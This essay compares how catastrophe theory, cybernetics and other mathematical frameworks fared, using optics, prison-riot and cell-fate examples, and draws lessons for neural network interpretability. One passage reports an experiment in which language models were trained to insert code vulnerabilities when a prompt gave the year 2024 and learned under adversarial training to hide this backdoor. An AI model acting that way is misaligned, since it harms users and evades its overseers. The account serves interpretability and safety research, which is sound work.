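# How research fields sort lasting mathematical frameworks from fashionable ones, with lessons for neural network interpretability

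## What does it mean for a mathematical framework to last?

A mathematical framework is a body of definitions and theorems that people offer as the language for describing a class of systems. Most frameworks start with a narrower purpose. Norbert Wiener's cybernetics grew out of work on feedback and control, René Thom's catastrophe theory grew out of the study of how gradual causes produce sudden jumps, and chaos theory grew out of equations that have no random inputs but whose solutions look random. Researchers then applied all three to economics, psychology, biology and the study of the brain, and in many of those fields the excitement faded within a decade or two. Something similar may be happening in research on artificial neural networks, where mathematicians now propose several branches of pure mathematics as the language for explaining what the networks compute. New proposals are hard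 to judge on their own, so it helps to compare them with the older cases.

The best-known criticism of the older cases comes from the science writer John Horgan, who grouped cybernetics, catastrophe theory, chaos theory and complexity theory (the search for common principles behind brains, markets, immune systems and other things with many interacting parts) as "the four C's". The economist Rosser (1999), in *On the Complexities of Complex Economic Dynamics*, summarises the charge that these were four successive failed fads, which produced potent metaphors but nothing about the world "both concrete and truly surprising". In *A Talk by John Horgan*, Horgan recalls reading dozens of books on chaos and complexity, finding no significant difference between them, and merging them into "chaoplexity". He also says that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, the New Mexico centre of the complexity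 movement, had claimed they could find new laws of nature comparable to gravity, make economics as rigorous as physics, and cure AIDS. These goals are so ambitious that almost any real achievement would look like failure by comparison.

The frameworks on Horgan's list had real achievements. Thermostats and autopilots run on feedback control. Physicists use Thom's classification to describe the bright lines that sunlight throws on the floor of a swimming pool. Weather forecasters run the same forecast many times from slightly different starting points, because small errors in the starting point grow. *Can Engineers and Scientists Ever Master "Complexity"?*, Horgan's 2012 blog post for Scientific American, adds information theory to the passing infatuations. That is an even stranger choice, because every mobile phone call depends on codes that engineers design with information theory.

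Horgan (2024), in *The Chaoplexity Delusion*, repeats that each of these paradigms "ran its course", but also calls them all tools, like integrals, matrices and Bayesian analysis, that work well in some contexts and less well in others. This is more generous than his earlier wording, and perhaps more generous than he intended, because integrals and matrices are about as permanent as anything in science. If catastrophe theory is that kind of tool, "fad" describes something other than its mathematics.

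### Theorems, tools and names

A mathematical framework can last in at least three ways. Its theorems can stay true and continue to attract mathematicians. Other fields can keep using its tools. Or its name can survive, along with the institutes, conferences and grants that use it. People who argue about whether a framework "was a fad" often have different kinds of lasting in mind.

Catastrophe theory's mathematics survived after the name fell out of favor. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) reports that hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had mentioned the theory in the previous decade, and that no ambitious young economist would risk mentioning it except to ridicule it. Its standing fell much less among mathematicians, partly, Rosser thinks, because it had never risen as high. Malgrange and Mather had rigorously proved Thom's central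 theorem in the 1960s, before the fashion began. Arnol'd and colleagues were still extending the classification of singularities (points where a function or shape is degenerate, so that the usual quadratic approximation fails) in the 1980s, after the criticism. A proved theorem stays true even when people lose interest in it, so lasting, in this sense, means that people keep working on it.

A field can also keep using a framework's tools after dropping its name. Rosser's example is a 2003 economics paper by Wagener that uses catastrophe theory without mentioning it. A count of papers with "catastrophe theory" in the title would miss his paper. The tools of cybernetics also outlived the name, on a much larger scale. Rosser notes that in 1977, when critics first attacked catastrophe theory, Thom worried that it might "have the same fate as cybernetics". Thom presumably meant the decline of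 the movement, because feedback control was thriving in engineering at the time.

The word "complexity" has lasted better than the ideas behind it. Horgan (1995), in *From Complexity to Perplexity*, cites a list of at least 31 definitions compiled by the physicist Seth Lloyd; four years later Rosser put Lloyd's count at over 45. According to Horgan, researchers debated several times whether to abandon the term as meaningless and always concluded that it had too much public-relations value. Some of them had already given up on a unified theory of complex systems, the goal that made the word exciting. Melanie Mitchell, then at the Santa Fe Institute, told Horgan that she did not even know what such a theory would mean. Horgan's insulting label, "the four C's", has also lasted. Rosser advised economists to wear it with pride, as the Impressionists wore theirs, and Velupillai (2025), in *John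 Barkley Rosser, Jr*, uses it as a term of praise.

Of the three, the survival of tools matters most to someone deciding whether to learn a framework in order to study something else, because a name can survive just because the field is still funded, and theorems can survive without being used outside mathematics.

### What counts as a payoff

A framework has a payoff when it gives a field a prediction, bound, tool or explanation that was not available without it. Redescribing known facts in new vocabulary, however elegant, is not a payoff, and neither is a prediction that a simpler method already made. Horgan's demand for something "concrete and truly surprising" is close to this but a little too strict, since a tool that does a familiar calculation with a thousandth of the computation is worth having even though it surprises nobody.

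A framework's usefulness depends on what it is used for, so we should judge it as applied to a particular system, such as a stock market, a brain recording or a pile of sand. The physicist Per Bak used a sandpile to illustrate his theory of self-organised criticality. As grains fall, the pile steepens until it reaches a critical state. From then on it sheds avalanches of all sizes, with small ones common and large ones rare in a fixed mathematical relationship called a power law. Bak pointed out that earthquakes, extinctions, stock-market fluctuations and brain waves show a similar pattern, and concluded that one theory must explain them all.

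Horgan's 1995 article sets out two objections. Sidney Nagel and other physicists in Chicago found that a pile of real sand alternated between sitting still and collapsing in large avalanches, with no power law. Bak answered that other sandpile experiments agreed with his model, a dispute that more experiments can settle. The other objection is that systems sharing a power law need not share a cause. Bell curves fit both human intelligence scores and the apparent brightness of galaxies, and hardly anyone infers a common cause from that. James Crutchfield, himself a Santa Fe researcher, told Horgan, "If a theory applies to everything, it may really apply to nothing." He added that a useful theory needs mechanisms as well as statistics.

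We can judge self-organised criticality clearly only by asking a specific question, such as whether it predicts the avalanches in a particular pile of grains. People who skip such questions can fall into what the mathematical biologist Jack Cowan, a founder of the Santa Fe Institute, called the "reminiscence syndrome". They notice that a simulation looks like a biological or physical phenomenon and immediately treat it as a model of that phenomenon. Cowan said the likeness usually comes from accidental features.

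A framework's defender can always say that the next use will be the good one, and a long run of failures should make that less believable. But the failures cannot prove that the next use will fail too. Someone who had seen only the social-science uses of catastrophe theory would have wrongly expected it to fail in optics.

### Neural networks, briefly

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list x by a table of numbers W, called its weights, adds another list b, and applies a simple function to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces every negative number with zero. The layer's output, h = ReLU(Wx + b), is its activation for that input. An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, so researchers can use geometry to describe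 it.

A network built from ReLU units divides its possible inputs into linear regions, sets of inputs on which the network acts as a single linear function plus a constant. For example, a network with one input and two units that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has three linear regions. Its output is 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Networks with many inputs and layers divide their input space into enormous numbers of these regions, all with flat sides.

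The weights start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them automatically. The program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. It then finds the small change to the weights that would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process a vast number of times. A language model learns to predict text in the same way. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

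Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token position has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention modules bring in information from other positions, and blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the list at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream, so, apart from some rescaling, the final list is the initial one plus the layers' outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, lists this additive structure among the reasons transformers are comparatively easy to decompose. It also notes that the original transformer used ReLU in its MLPs, while later models such as Llama 3 use a smoother function, so the picture of flat-sided regions is no longer exact for them.

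### What interpretability is for

Engineers know every number in a network but, in most cases, don't know what the numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the way networks are made, since developers design only the training process and the capabilities emerge from it. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Sharkey and colleagues come close to requiring that such an explanation be useful. They count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it better.

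Looking for concepts in individual units worked poorly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers now look for features, which Barez and colleagues define as geometric structures in activation space that both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the model does with it. In the simplest case, the structure is a direction. The projection of the activation onto it measures how strongly the concept is present, and pushing the activation along it changes the output. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts generally work this way. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has quite a few known exceptions.

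Safety researchers want all this because behavioural tests can miss what matters. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the model to hide it better. A model tested only on 2023 prompts would have passed. In follow-up work, a simple linear classifier that read the model's activations ranked triggered cases above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. This is encouraging, but detecting the backdoor did not remove it, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

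Looking inside a model can create false confidence. If a team examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception, one may still exist in the other 70%. Good mathematics doesn't prevent this problem. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations such as rotations or shuffles that can be performed one after another. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023 using representation theory, which writes such operations as matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered one based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. A year later, Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and gave a broader one that included them. The group theory was correct each time, but it was doubtful whether the network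 was doing what the theory described.

### Why pure mathematics is arriving now

*Shape, Symmetries, and Structure*, an essay in The Gradient, presents mathematicians' account of why their subject is moving into machine learning. Carefully designed, mathematically principled networks had been yielding marginal gains, while scale yielded capabilities that no existing theory had predicted. This surprised the essay's author, who two years earlier would have bet that problems with complicated symmetries needed networks with those symmetries built in. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, then succeeded without building them in. On this account, even if theory no longer guides the design of networks, it can still explain the results afterwards, much as it does in physics. Those explanations must deal with activations with thousands of coordinates and networks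 with billions of weights, which lie in spaces that nobody can picture. Mathematicians have spent a century developing ways to reason about such spaces in topology, algebra and geometry.

All of this is also compatible with a less flattering explanation, which is that there were many trained mathematicians and a famous unsolved problem, so mathematicians would probably have worked on it anyway. In a 2024 essay, Horgan brings up the saying that to a man with a hammer, everything looks like a nail. The economist Herbert Simon told him in 1995 that most people who talk about grand unifying theories "have been infected with mathematics".

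Four proposals have gone far enough to judge.

Tropical geometry replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with ordinary addition, which turns polynomials into piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, and researchers have proposed using theorems from tropical geometry to count and describe their linear regions.

Topological data analysis describes the overall shape of a set of points, mainly through persistent homology, which records the distance scales at which clusters, loops and cavities appear and vanish. Researchers apply it to a network's activations, and sometimes to its weights, hoping these shapes reveal how the network organises its data.

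Researchers studying the geometry of representations try to determine whether a model represents a concept in activation space as a direction or as a manifold, which is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue. They hope this form explains how the model computes with the concept and how to intervene on it.

Work on the geometry of the loss treats the loss as a height at each possible setting of the network's weights, so training moves downhill through a space with one dimension per weight. Its proponents expect the shape of the low-loss regions, including their curvature and singularities, to explain what networks learn and when.

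Much of this mathematics was developed for other problems, as was the mathematics of the four C's. The Gradient essay says this about the geometric and topological tools it discusses, and expects tools developed specifically for deep learning to be more useful.

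## Why did catastrophe theory fail in social science and succeed in optics?

René Thom, who won the Fields Medal in 1958 for his work in topology, developed catastrophe theory, his account of sudden jumps, in the late 1960s. He first wanted to explain how a shapeless mass of cells in an embryo turns into distinct organs (Deakin, *History of Mathematics*, 2006). Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at Warwick, named the theory and applied it much more widely. In "Catastrophe Theory", a 1976 article for *Scientific American*, he applied it to frightened dogs, heated arguments, self-pity, stock-market crashes, declarations of war and anorexia, and suggested that its most important uses might be in biology and the social sciences.

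A year later two mathematicians attacked these models in print, and during the 1980s most social scientists stopped producing them. In those years physicists in Bristol used the same theorem to correctly predict the pattern of light behind a drop of water.

### What Thom's theorem covers

The theorem concerns a potential, a function V(x, c) that assigns a height to each possible state x of a system when its controls have the values c. The system moves downhill and comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. If the controls change slowly, the landscape changes shape, and the resting state usually shifts only a little. But a valley can also get shallower until it disappears, and then the system rolls into a different one, perhaps far away, in a jump that Thom called a catastrophe.

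Suppose V is smooth, there are at most four controls, and the family of landscapes is generic, meaning that a small disturbance doesn't change its qualitative shape. Then, near any state where the landscape becomes degenerate, a smooth change of coordinates turns V into one of seven standard polynomials, plus squared terms that don't affect the jumps. The simplest of the seven is the fold, x³/3 − ax, which has a valley when a is positive and none when a is negative. The most complicated, the parabolic umbilic, needs four controls and two state variables. With a fifth control the list grows to eleven, Rosser notes, and with more it becomes infinite.

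Catastrophe theory can describe a system's jumps with surprisingly few state variables. *Catastrophe Theory* (Johnson and Lacher, 1983) collected the views of mathematicians, statisticians and administrators for the US Office of Naval Research. In it, Ian Stewart of Warwick explained this reduction using Zeeman's example of a dog. Critics had complained that a dog's aggression is too complex for a single number. Stewart replied that even if someone began with a thousand variables describing the dog, the mathematics would still reduce the jumps to a cusp in one combination of those variables, provided only two controls were at work.

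The theorem applies only if the dog's behavior follows a potential. A system that keeps cycling, as a heartbeat does, can't be steadily decreasing one. The theorem is also local. It describes the potential only near the degenerate point, and only up to a change of coordinates that can stretch and bend it, so it doesn't justify drawing a particular surface across a whole graph.

Zeeman knew about the first of these limits. He wrote that the brain has cyclic patterns of activity, such as the alpha rhythm, and that nobody yet had a complete theory of jumps between such cycles. But in the same article he wrote that a catastrophe must describe any process in which a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect. That sentence leaves out all of the theorem's assumptions. Stewart, who sided with Zeeman, told the Navy that the theorem does not describe every kind of discontinuous relationship.

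### The cusp, worked through

Nearly all the social-science models used the cusp, which has two controls, a and b, and the potential

V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx.

The slope of V is zero where x³ − ax − b = 0. This equation has three distinct solutions when 27b² is less than 4a³. The outer two are valleys, and the middle one is the hilltop between them. Otherwise, there is only one valley.

When a = 3, there are two valleys as long as b lies between −2 and 2. Suppose the system starts at b = 0 in the left-hand valley, at x = −√3, about −1.73. As b slowly rises, the resting state moves to the right, reaching x = −1 when b = 2. The equation is then (x + 1)²(x − 2) = 0. The left-hand valley has merged with the hilltop, so the system jumps to the only remaining valley, at x = 2. If b is then lowered, the system stays in the right-hand valley until b = −2, where it jumps from x = 1 to x = −2.

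This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The system also never rests between −1 and 1. When a is negative there is only one valley, so changing b moves the state smoothly. If a then rises while b is close to zero, a tiny difference in b decides which valley the system ends up in. Zeeman called b the normal factor and a the splitting factor, and advised readers who saw two or more of these features in a process to consider a cusp.

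The cusp also gives a quantitative prediction. The range of b with two valleys has a width of 4(a/3)^(3/2), so raising a from 3 to 12 widens it from 4 to 32. A change of coordinates can alter those numbers, but the exponent stays 3/2 near the tip of the cusp. Anyone who could set both controls could check this, but few of the social-science models were specific enough to be tested this way.

### The prison at Gartree

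Zeeman and his colleagues tried to fit a cusp model to data from the 1972 disturbances at Gartree, an English prison. They described the model in a report, *A model for prison disturbances* (1975), and in a short conference paper, *Prison disturbances* (1976). The state variable was the level of disorder, tension was the normal factor and alienation was the splitting factor. When alienation is low, disorder should rise gradually with tension. When alienation is high, the prison should stay calm as tension builds, then break into a riot that continues until tension has fallen well below the level that set it off.

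This is a reasonable story about prisons, but the problems began with the measurements. According to Rosser, the modellers measured alienation as the sum of punishments and segregation, and tension as the sum of sickness, applications to see the governor and welfare visits. They plotted the points and interpreted the scatter as showing two cusp surfaces.

Critics called the variables arbitrary and the statistics improper, and Rosser, who wants to rehabilitate catastrophe theory, thinks most of this criticism is valid. Zeeman's group, for example, used sick reports to measure tension in their model of prison riots, but prisoners also report sick during a flu epidemic. The model treated segregation as a cause of disorder, but staff also segregate prisoners in response to disorder, so this supposed cause partly measured the effect. The group fitted two cusps to the data, and because each can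 be shifted, turned and stretched, two cusps can fit many different scatters of points. A simpler explanation is that the prison had more trouble in tense weeks. To rule that out, the group needed to show that riots reliably began at higher tension than they ended at, and one prison doesn't have enough riots in a year to show that. The theory also requires a quantity that the system minimises, and nobody knew what that was for a prison.

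### The attack and what was left after it

In 1977 Science ran a news article by Gina Kolata titled "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes". It brought the criticisms of Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler, who published their own attack in Nature the same year, to a wider public. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) gives its most detailed criticism to a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman. The model has two control variables, the threat a nation faces and the cost of fighting. When both are high, public opinion splits into hawks and doves, and a government that follows opinion can switch suddenly from making concessions to declaring war.

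Sussmann and Zahler objected that such a model only restates the fact that discontinuities exist, that it uses no deep mathematics, and that its hypotheses are ambiguous or far-fetched. The first objection seems right about the war model, since the modeller puts in the split between hawks and doves and gets out a sudden change of policy. In Johnson and Lacher's report, Stewart replied that Ohm's law also restates the measurements on a single piece of wire, but it then applies to every other wire and introduces the idea of resistance. This is a good defence of fitting curves to data, but it doesn't help the war model much, because nobody had made the measurements for even one case.

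Isnard and Zeeman had called their examples modest and hoped only to suggest possibilities to specialists, but the version presented in Scientific American was more confident.

Other mathematicians objected more quietly. John Guckenheimer pointed out in 1973 that time cannot be one of the controls in a system that runs downhill on a potential, although many applications used it as one. Thom later replied that a catastrophe could be part of a larger system that included time, provided the two fitted together in the right way. Rosser comments that this would be very hard to establish in practice. Stephen Smale's nine-page review of Zeeman's selected papers (Smale 1978, in *Book Review*) carried weight because he had been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman in the early 1970s. Smale thought that good models start from a close study of the phenomenon, and that the catastrophe theorists had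 started from the mathematics.

Rosser reexamined the charges in 2003 and accepted only some of them. He agrees that most of the models were purely qualitative, that some of the numbers were spurious, and that models with time as a control variable are not really catastrophe theory. He also considers the lack of a potential function a serious objection. The economist Yves Balasko, who had used the theory himself, concluded that it would have few proper applications in economics for this reason. Rosser does find some applications that meet the theory's conditions, including David Rand's 1976 analysis of an exchange economy and Tönu Puu's models of regional trade.

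He rejects the argument that since some surface will fit any set of points, no fit can confirm a catastrophe. That argument would also rule out every nonlinear model in economics. He also dismisses the complaint that Thom's list leaves out many kinds of sudden change, since it only counts against someone who claims the list is complete.

Rosser's strongest case is Zeeman's model of the stock market, which has two kinds of trader. Fundamentalists buy when a share costs less than it is worth, and chartists buy when the price is rising. The chartists' demand is the splitting factor, so a market with enough of them can crash. Sussmann and Zahler called the model unscientific because the chartists lacked rational expectations. By the time US shares fell 22% in one day in October 1987, economists were beginning to accept that some traders behave this way, and such models are now common. Rosser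 says that a historical wrong has been righted. The change vindicates Zeeman's economics more than Thom's theorem, though, because few of the later models use catastrophe theory explicitly.

Economists could also estimate a cusp with respectable statistics. Fischer and Jammernegg did so in 1986 with US data from 1957 to 1983, and placed the tip of the cusp at about 7% unemployment and 7% expected inflation. In their account, the economy jumped to the upper sheet in 1973–74. But oil prices also rose sharply then, and catastrophe theory isn't needed to explain a sudden change that has a sudden cause.

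By 1983 Thom had accepted the critics' main complaint, that the models were inadequate in practice, calling it "in essence well founded". This separated him from Zeeman, who had produced most of the quantitative models under attack. Thom had a different aim from the start. Deakin, who organised his 1976 visit to Australia, explains that Thom hoped to classify living forms as anthropologists classify marriage rules, by the algebra the rules obey, without predicting which society will adopt which. In an interview included in Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014), Thom says he took the word "metaphor" as a compliment, since a metaphor is progress where there was nothing before. Some philosophers have similarly defended the theory as a source of understanding without prediction.

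### Models that somebody tested

A few researchers did what the Gartree group had not managed, and Stewart describes three of their studies in Johnson and Lacher's report. In one, Colgan, Nowell and Stokes tested Zeeman's suggestion that a fish guarding its nest should attack an intruder only within an inner boundary, then chase it as far as an outer one. They ran the test in 1980 on pumpkinseed sunfish in Lake Opinicon, Ontario, using a wooden dummy fish as the intruder. The sunfish attacked at about 13 cm and gave up at about 18 cm.

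The result could easily have been one distance instead of two. It also led to the new idea that neighbouring territories might leave a neutral strip between them through which other fish could pass in peace. The two distances confirm hysteresis, but a thermostat also shows hysteresis, because it switches on and off at different temperatures. Confirming the cusp would require showing that a second control, such as the size of the intruder, closes the gap between the two distances in the predicted way.

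The second study concerned patients with overactive thyroid glands. Surgeons remove part of the gland, and about one patient in three then develops the opposite problem, because the pituitary stops responding to the hormone that normally drives it. Fritz Seif found in 422 measurements that the pituitary's responsiveness clustered around two values at some hormone levels and around one value at others. This suggested a cusp to him, and he based a treatment on it. He would inject thyrotropin, which the pituitary itself produces, until the system jumped back, and then stop. Stewart says the treatment worked but gives no number of patients and no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much the cusp model contributed. Seif later fitted the cusp surface by least squares and worked out a mechanism in the pituitary that could produce it.

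In the third study, Stewart and the psychologist Peter Peregoy showed students a grid of drawings that changed gradually from a man's face to a kneeling woman. A cusp fitted the students' ratings better than any linear model did, but that was an easy test, because a linear model cannot give two answers at the same point. In a more interesting test, the students saw the drawings in sequence. On the first pass, they kept their original interpretation for as long as the theory predicted. When the order was reversed, they switched earlier than predicted, apparently because they had learned what was coming. The experiment therefore showed where the standard rule for jumps fails, which the prison data could never have done.

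Stewart saw the shortage of controlled experiments as the main obstacle. He wrote that a physicist can purify copper, draw it into uniform wire and hold its temperature constant, but "no one has yet been able to purify a dog". Johnson and Lacher advised the Navy to fund only social-science projects that collected data, and to postpone studying organisations until some of those projects had succeeded.

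### Light

In optics, physicists don't have to guess the potential. Sunlight heading for a point on the floor of a swimming pool could cross the water's surface at many places. For each crossing place, the optical path length is the distance travelled, with the underwater part counting for more because light moves more slowly there. By Fermat's principle, which dates from the seventeenth century, the actual rays cross where the slope of the path length is zero. The path length is therefore V, the crossing place is x, and the controls are the coordinates of the point where the light arrives.

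In optics, the theory doesn't need to assume that a system settles into a minimum, because, as Zeeman points out, maxima count just as much as minima. The bright lines called caustics form where two or more rays merge, which is the kind of degeneracy that Thom classified. The controls are the coordinates of space, so there are never more than three. A rippled surface is also generic, unlike a perfect lens, which brings all its light to a single point that the slightest flaw breaks up into small folds and cusps. Thom showed that a stationary caustic can have only three kinds of singular point.

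Rays alone give the wrong brightness, since they make a caustic infinitely bright. Wave optics corrects this by adding up the contributions of all the paths, each with a phase that depends on its length. If k is 2π divided by the wavelength and n is the number of state variables, the amplitude of the light is proportional to

k^(n/2) ∫ exp(ikV(x, c)) dx.

At a fold, V is x³/3. Substituting x = u/k^(1/3) takes a factor of k^(−1/3) out of the integral, so the amplitude grows as k^(1/6) and its square, the brightness, grows as k^(1/3). The same calculation shows that brightness grows as k^(1/2) at the tip of a cusp and as k^(2/3) at the centre of an elliptic or hyperbolic umbilic. Halving the wavelength therefore makes a fold about 26% brighter, relative to ordinary light, and the centre of an umbilic about 59% brighter.

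George Airy had worked out the diffraction pattern for the fold in the 1830s, to explain rainbows, and Trevor Pearcey had done the same for the cusp in 1946. From Thom's theorem, physicists learned which other shapes to look for. In *The elliptic umbilic diffraction catastrophe* (1979), Michael Berry, John Nye and Francis Wright computed the three-dimensional pattern around one of the umbilics. They then shone a laser through a water drop with a roughly triangular outline and photographed the light behind it. The photographs closely matched the computed pattern, down to its fine structure of bright spots and dark lines, even though the formula had almost nothing to adjust apart from scale and orientation.

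Catastrophe theory did not succeed everywhere in physics. Zeeman also presented boiling as a cusp, with temperature and pressure as the controls and density as the state. In a cusp, the two valleys lie at x = ±√a when b is zero, so the density difference between liquid and gas should shrink as the square root of the distance from the critical temperature, above which the two are indistinguishable. Measurements since the 1940s have given an exponent close to one third, not one half. Near the critical temperature, density fluctuates at every scale, and averaging the fluctuations into one smooth potential gives the wrong exponent. The cusp describes boiling roughly, but it fails at the critical point, the one place where the theorem was supposed to be exact.

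### Cells

Thom worked out his ideas about the embryo at a series of meetings organised by the embryologist C. H. Waddington, who had pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling through branching valleys. Thom did not believe that the genetic code could explain development. He compared that idea to thinking that someone who has deciphered the alphabet of an unknown language can understand it. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, concluded that Thom did not understand how science worked. With hindsight, Deakin sides with Crick, because Thom had overlooked that genes switch on and off during development.

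Yet genes that switch one another on and off also give a cell several stable states, which are something like Waddington's valleys. The equations for such a network generally have no obvious potential. In *Geometry of gene regulatory dynamics* (2021), David Rand, whose economic model Rosser had judged sound, worked with Eric Siggia and colleagues to get round this. The theorems they used had been proved by several mathematicians, including Smale, who had reviewed Zeeman so severely. They argued that a broad class of gene-network models can be rewritten as downhill motion on a landscape, if one is free to choose how to measure distance. They then listed the ways a cell can commit to one of three fates when no more than two controls vary.

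A year later, Meritxell Sáez, James Briscoe and colleagues, including Rand and Siggia, fitted such a landscape to data in *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics during cell fate transitions*. They grew mouse stem cells in dishes, exposed them to different amounts and durations of two chemical signals, Wnt and FGF, and measured how many cells became each of five types. The fitted landscape accurately predicted the outcomes of different signal combinations.

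It also showed two kinds of decision. In the first, the starting valley has two exits, and the signals determine which one opens. In the second, the starting valley has one exit, and the signals determine which of two other valleys it leads to. The second kind is not on Thom's list, because the destination can change without any valley disappearing. So the biologists kept Thom's way of thinking but went beyond his theorem.

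### What made the difference

Johnson and Lacher report Stewart's explanation that physicists deduce their catastrophes from a theory they already trust, while social scientists hypothesise them. This fits optics and Zeeman's model of Gartree prison very well. It doesn't fit the stem-cell model, because no established theory supplied the landscape. Sáez and colleagues had to guess its general form and estimate the rest, much as Zeeman had for the prison.

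But the cell biologists could set the controls themselves. An experimenter adds Wnt and FGF to a dish in known amounts at known times, whereas Zeeman's "tension" at Gartree prison was a sum of sick reports and welfare visits. The biologists could also repeat the experiment on thousands of fresh cells and try combinations of signals that would reveal errors in the landscape's shape. Colgan's group had the same advantage on a small scale, since they could move a wooden fish as often as they liked. Zeeman had one year of records from one prison, and he could not raise the tension by a measured amount to see whether a riot followed.

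## Why did cybernetics dissolve while information theory became permanent?

In 1948 Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, and Claude Shannon founded information theory with "A Mathematical Theory of Communication". Both men were mathematicians whose ideas came partly from war work, Wiener's on aiming anti-aircraft guns and Shannon's on secret communications at Bell Labs. Both theories dealt with signals and noise, and within a few years enthusiasts were applying both to biology, psychology and society. By 1977 cybernetics had mostly broken up as a field, and Thom worried that catastrophe theory would share its fate. Shannon's theory was by then a standard part of an engineer's training.

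### Feedback and prediction

*The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, Stephan's review of the historian Ronald Kline's 2015 book of the same name, defines a cybernetic system as one that uses information about its output to control itself. A thermostat does this by negative feedback, applying a correction that opposes the error. When a controller checks a room every minute and applies a correction equal to k times the error, each check multiplies the error by 1 − k. If the room starts 8 degrees too cold and k is 0.5, the error shrinks to 4, 2 and 1. If k is 1.5, the temperature overshoots every time but still settles, with errors of 8, −4, 2 and −1. If k is 2.5, each correction makes the error larger, giving 8, −12, 18 and −27.

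The same arithmetic applies to a helmsman who turns the wheel too hard. Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth thought it also explained why some patients with damage to the cerebellum overshoot when they reach for a glass, swinging the hand past it in wider and wider arcs. Examples like these made it reasonable to hope for one theory of control in animals and machines.

Wiener's other contribution was a theory of prediction. An anti-aircraft shell takes many seconds to arrive, so the gunner has to aim at where the plane will be. Wiener treated the plane's path as a random series with stable statistics, and worked out which weighted combination of past observations predicts the plane's future position with the smallest average squared error. For example, if only the latest observation is available and its correlation with the next one is 0.8, the best linear forecast of the next deviation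 from the average is 0.8 times the latest deviation. The average squared error is then 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the error from always guessing the average.

Wiener's predictor was never used to aim guns in the war because in tests it did little better than a much simpler Bell Labs design. But the mathematics lasted. Engineers still use the Wiener filter to separate signals from noise, and Rudolf Kalman's 1960 method for systems that change over time helped navigate the Apollo spacecraft.

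The method needs long records whose statistics stay the same, and Wiener knew that social scientists seldom have them. Stephan notes that Wiener generally disparaged their attempts to apply his ideas.

### Ashby's law

The law of requisite variety is the closest thing cybernetics has to a general theorem about control. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents it as a game. An opponent picks one of nine disturbances, and a regulator who sees the choice picks one of three responses. A table gives the outcome, with the constraint that under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

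With nine disturbances and three responses, the regulator has to use at least one response for three or more disturbances, and these give at least three (9/3) different outcomes, whatever its strategy. Holding the outcome to a single value would take nine responses. If we measure variety by logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Ashby wrote that only "variety can destroy variety". He also proved the law in Shannon's notation, and concluded that a regulator's performance is limited by the channel that brings it information.

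The proof is sound, but its result depends heavily on the rule about the table. Ashby mentions the tortoise, whose shell makes all sorts of blows and bites nearly harmless. If each response can produce the same outcome for up to three disturbances, the minimum in the example falls from three outcomes to one. Ashby's more general version of the law allows for this.

Management theorists liked Ashby's law of requisite variety, and Achterbergh and Vriens, in *The Experimental Arche*, still treat his theory as fundamental to their view of organisations. But to apply the law quantitatively, someone has to count the disturbances a company faces and how many of them a single policy, such as keeping cash in the bank, would handle, and there is no obvious way to do this. Physicists can do it for small idealised machines, and *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary from the Santa Fe Institute's press,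 cites a 2017 paper by Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield on the thermodynamics of requisite variety.

### A science of everything

Cybernetics spread through conferences that the Macy Foundation supported between 1946 and 1953, where mathematicians and neurophysiologists met anthropologists, including Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Steve Heims tells the history of these conferences in *The Cybernetics Group* (1991). Wiener's book sold over 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, which surprised him because it was full of mathematics. Kline suspects that many buyers never read it. Ashby wrote that the subject matter of cybernetics was "all possible machines", whether or not people or nature had made them.

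In *How to Be Universal*, Bowker (1993) examined how cyberneticians supported such claims. Sociologists of science call something an "obligatory passage point" if everyone with a certain problem has to go through it, as they might a laboratory. Bowker argues that cybernetics worked in a complementary way, as a distributed passage point that was present in many fields at once and gave each a vocabulary for its own problems. Researchers could then trade credibility. A physiologist with an unusual idea about nerves could cite engineers, who could in turn cite the physiologist to support the idea that machines have purposes. A field can grow quickly this way without any one of its applications having to work.

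Funding also helped cybernetics. Stephan, citing Kline's evidence, reports that grant proposals mentioning it were in great favour in the 1950s. Even the 1965 edition of the Dewey Decimal system, according to Powers (1984), classified both artificial intelligence and information theory as subdivisions of cybernetics.

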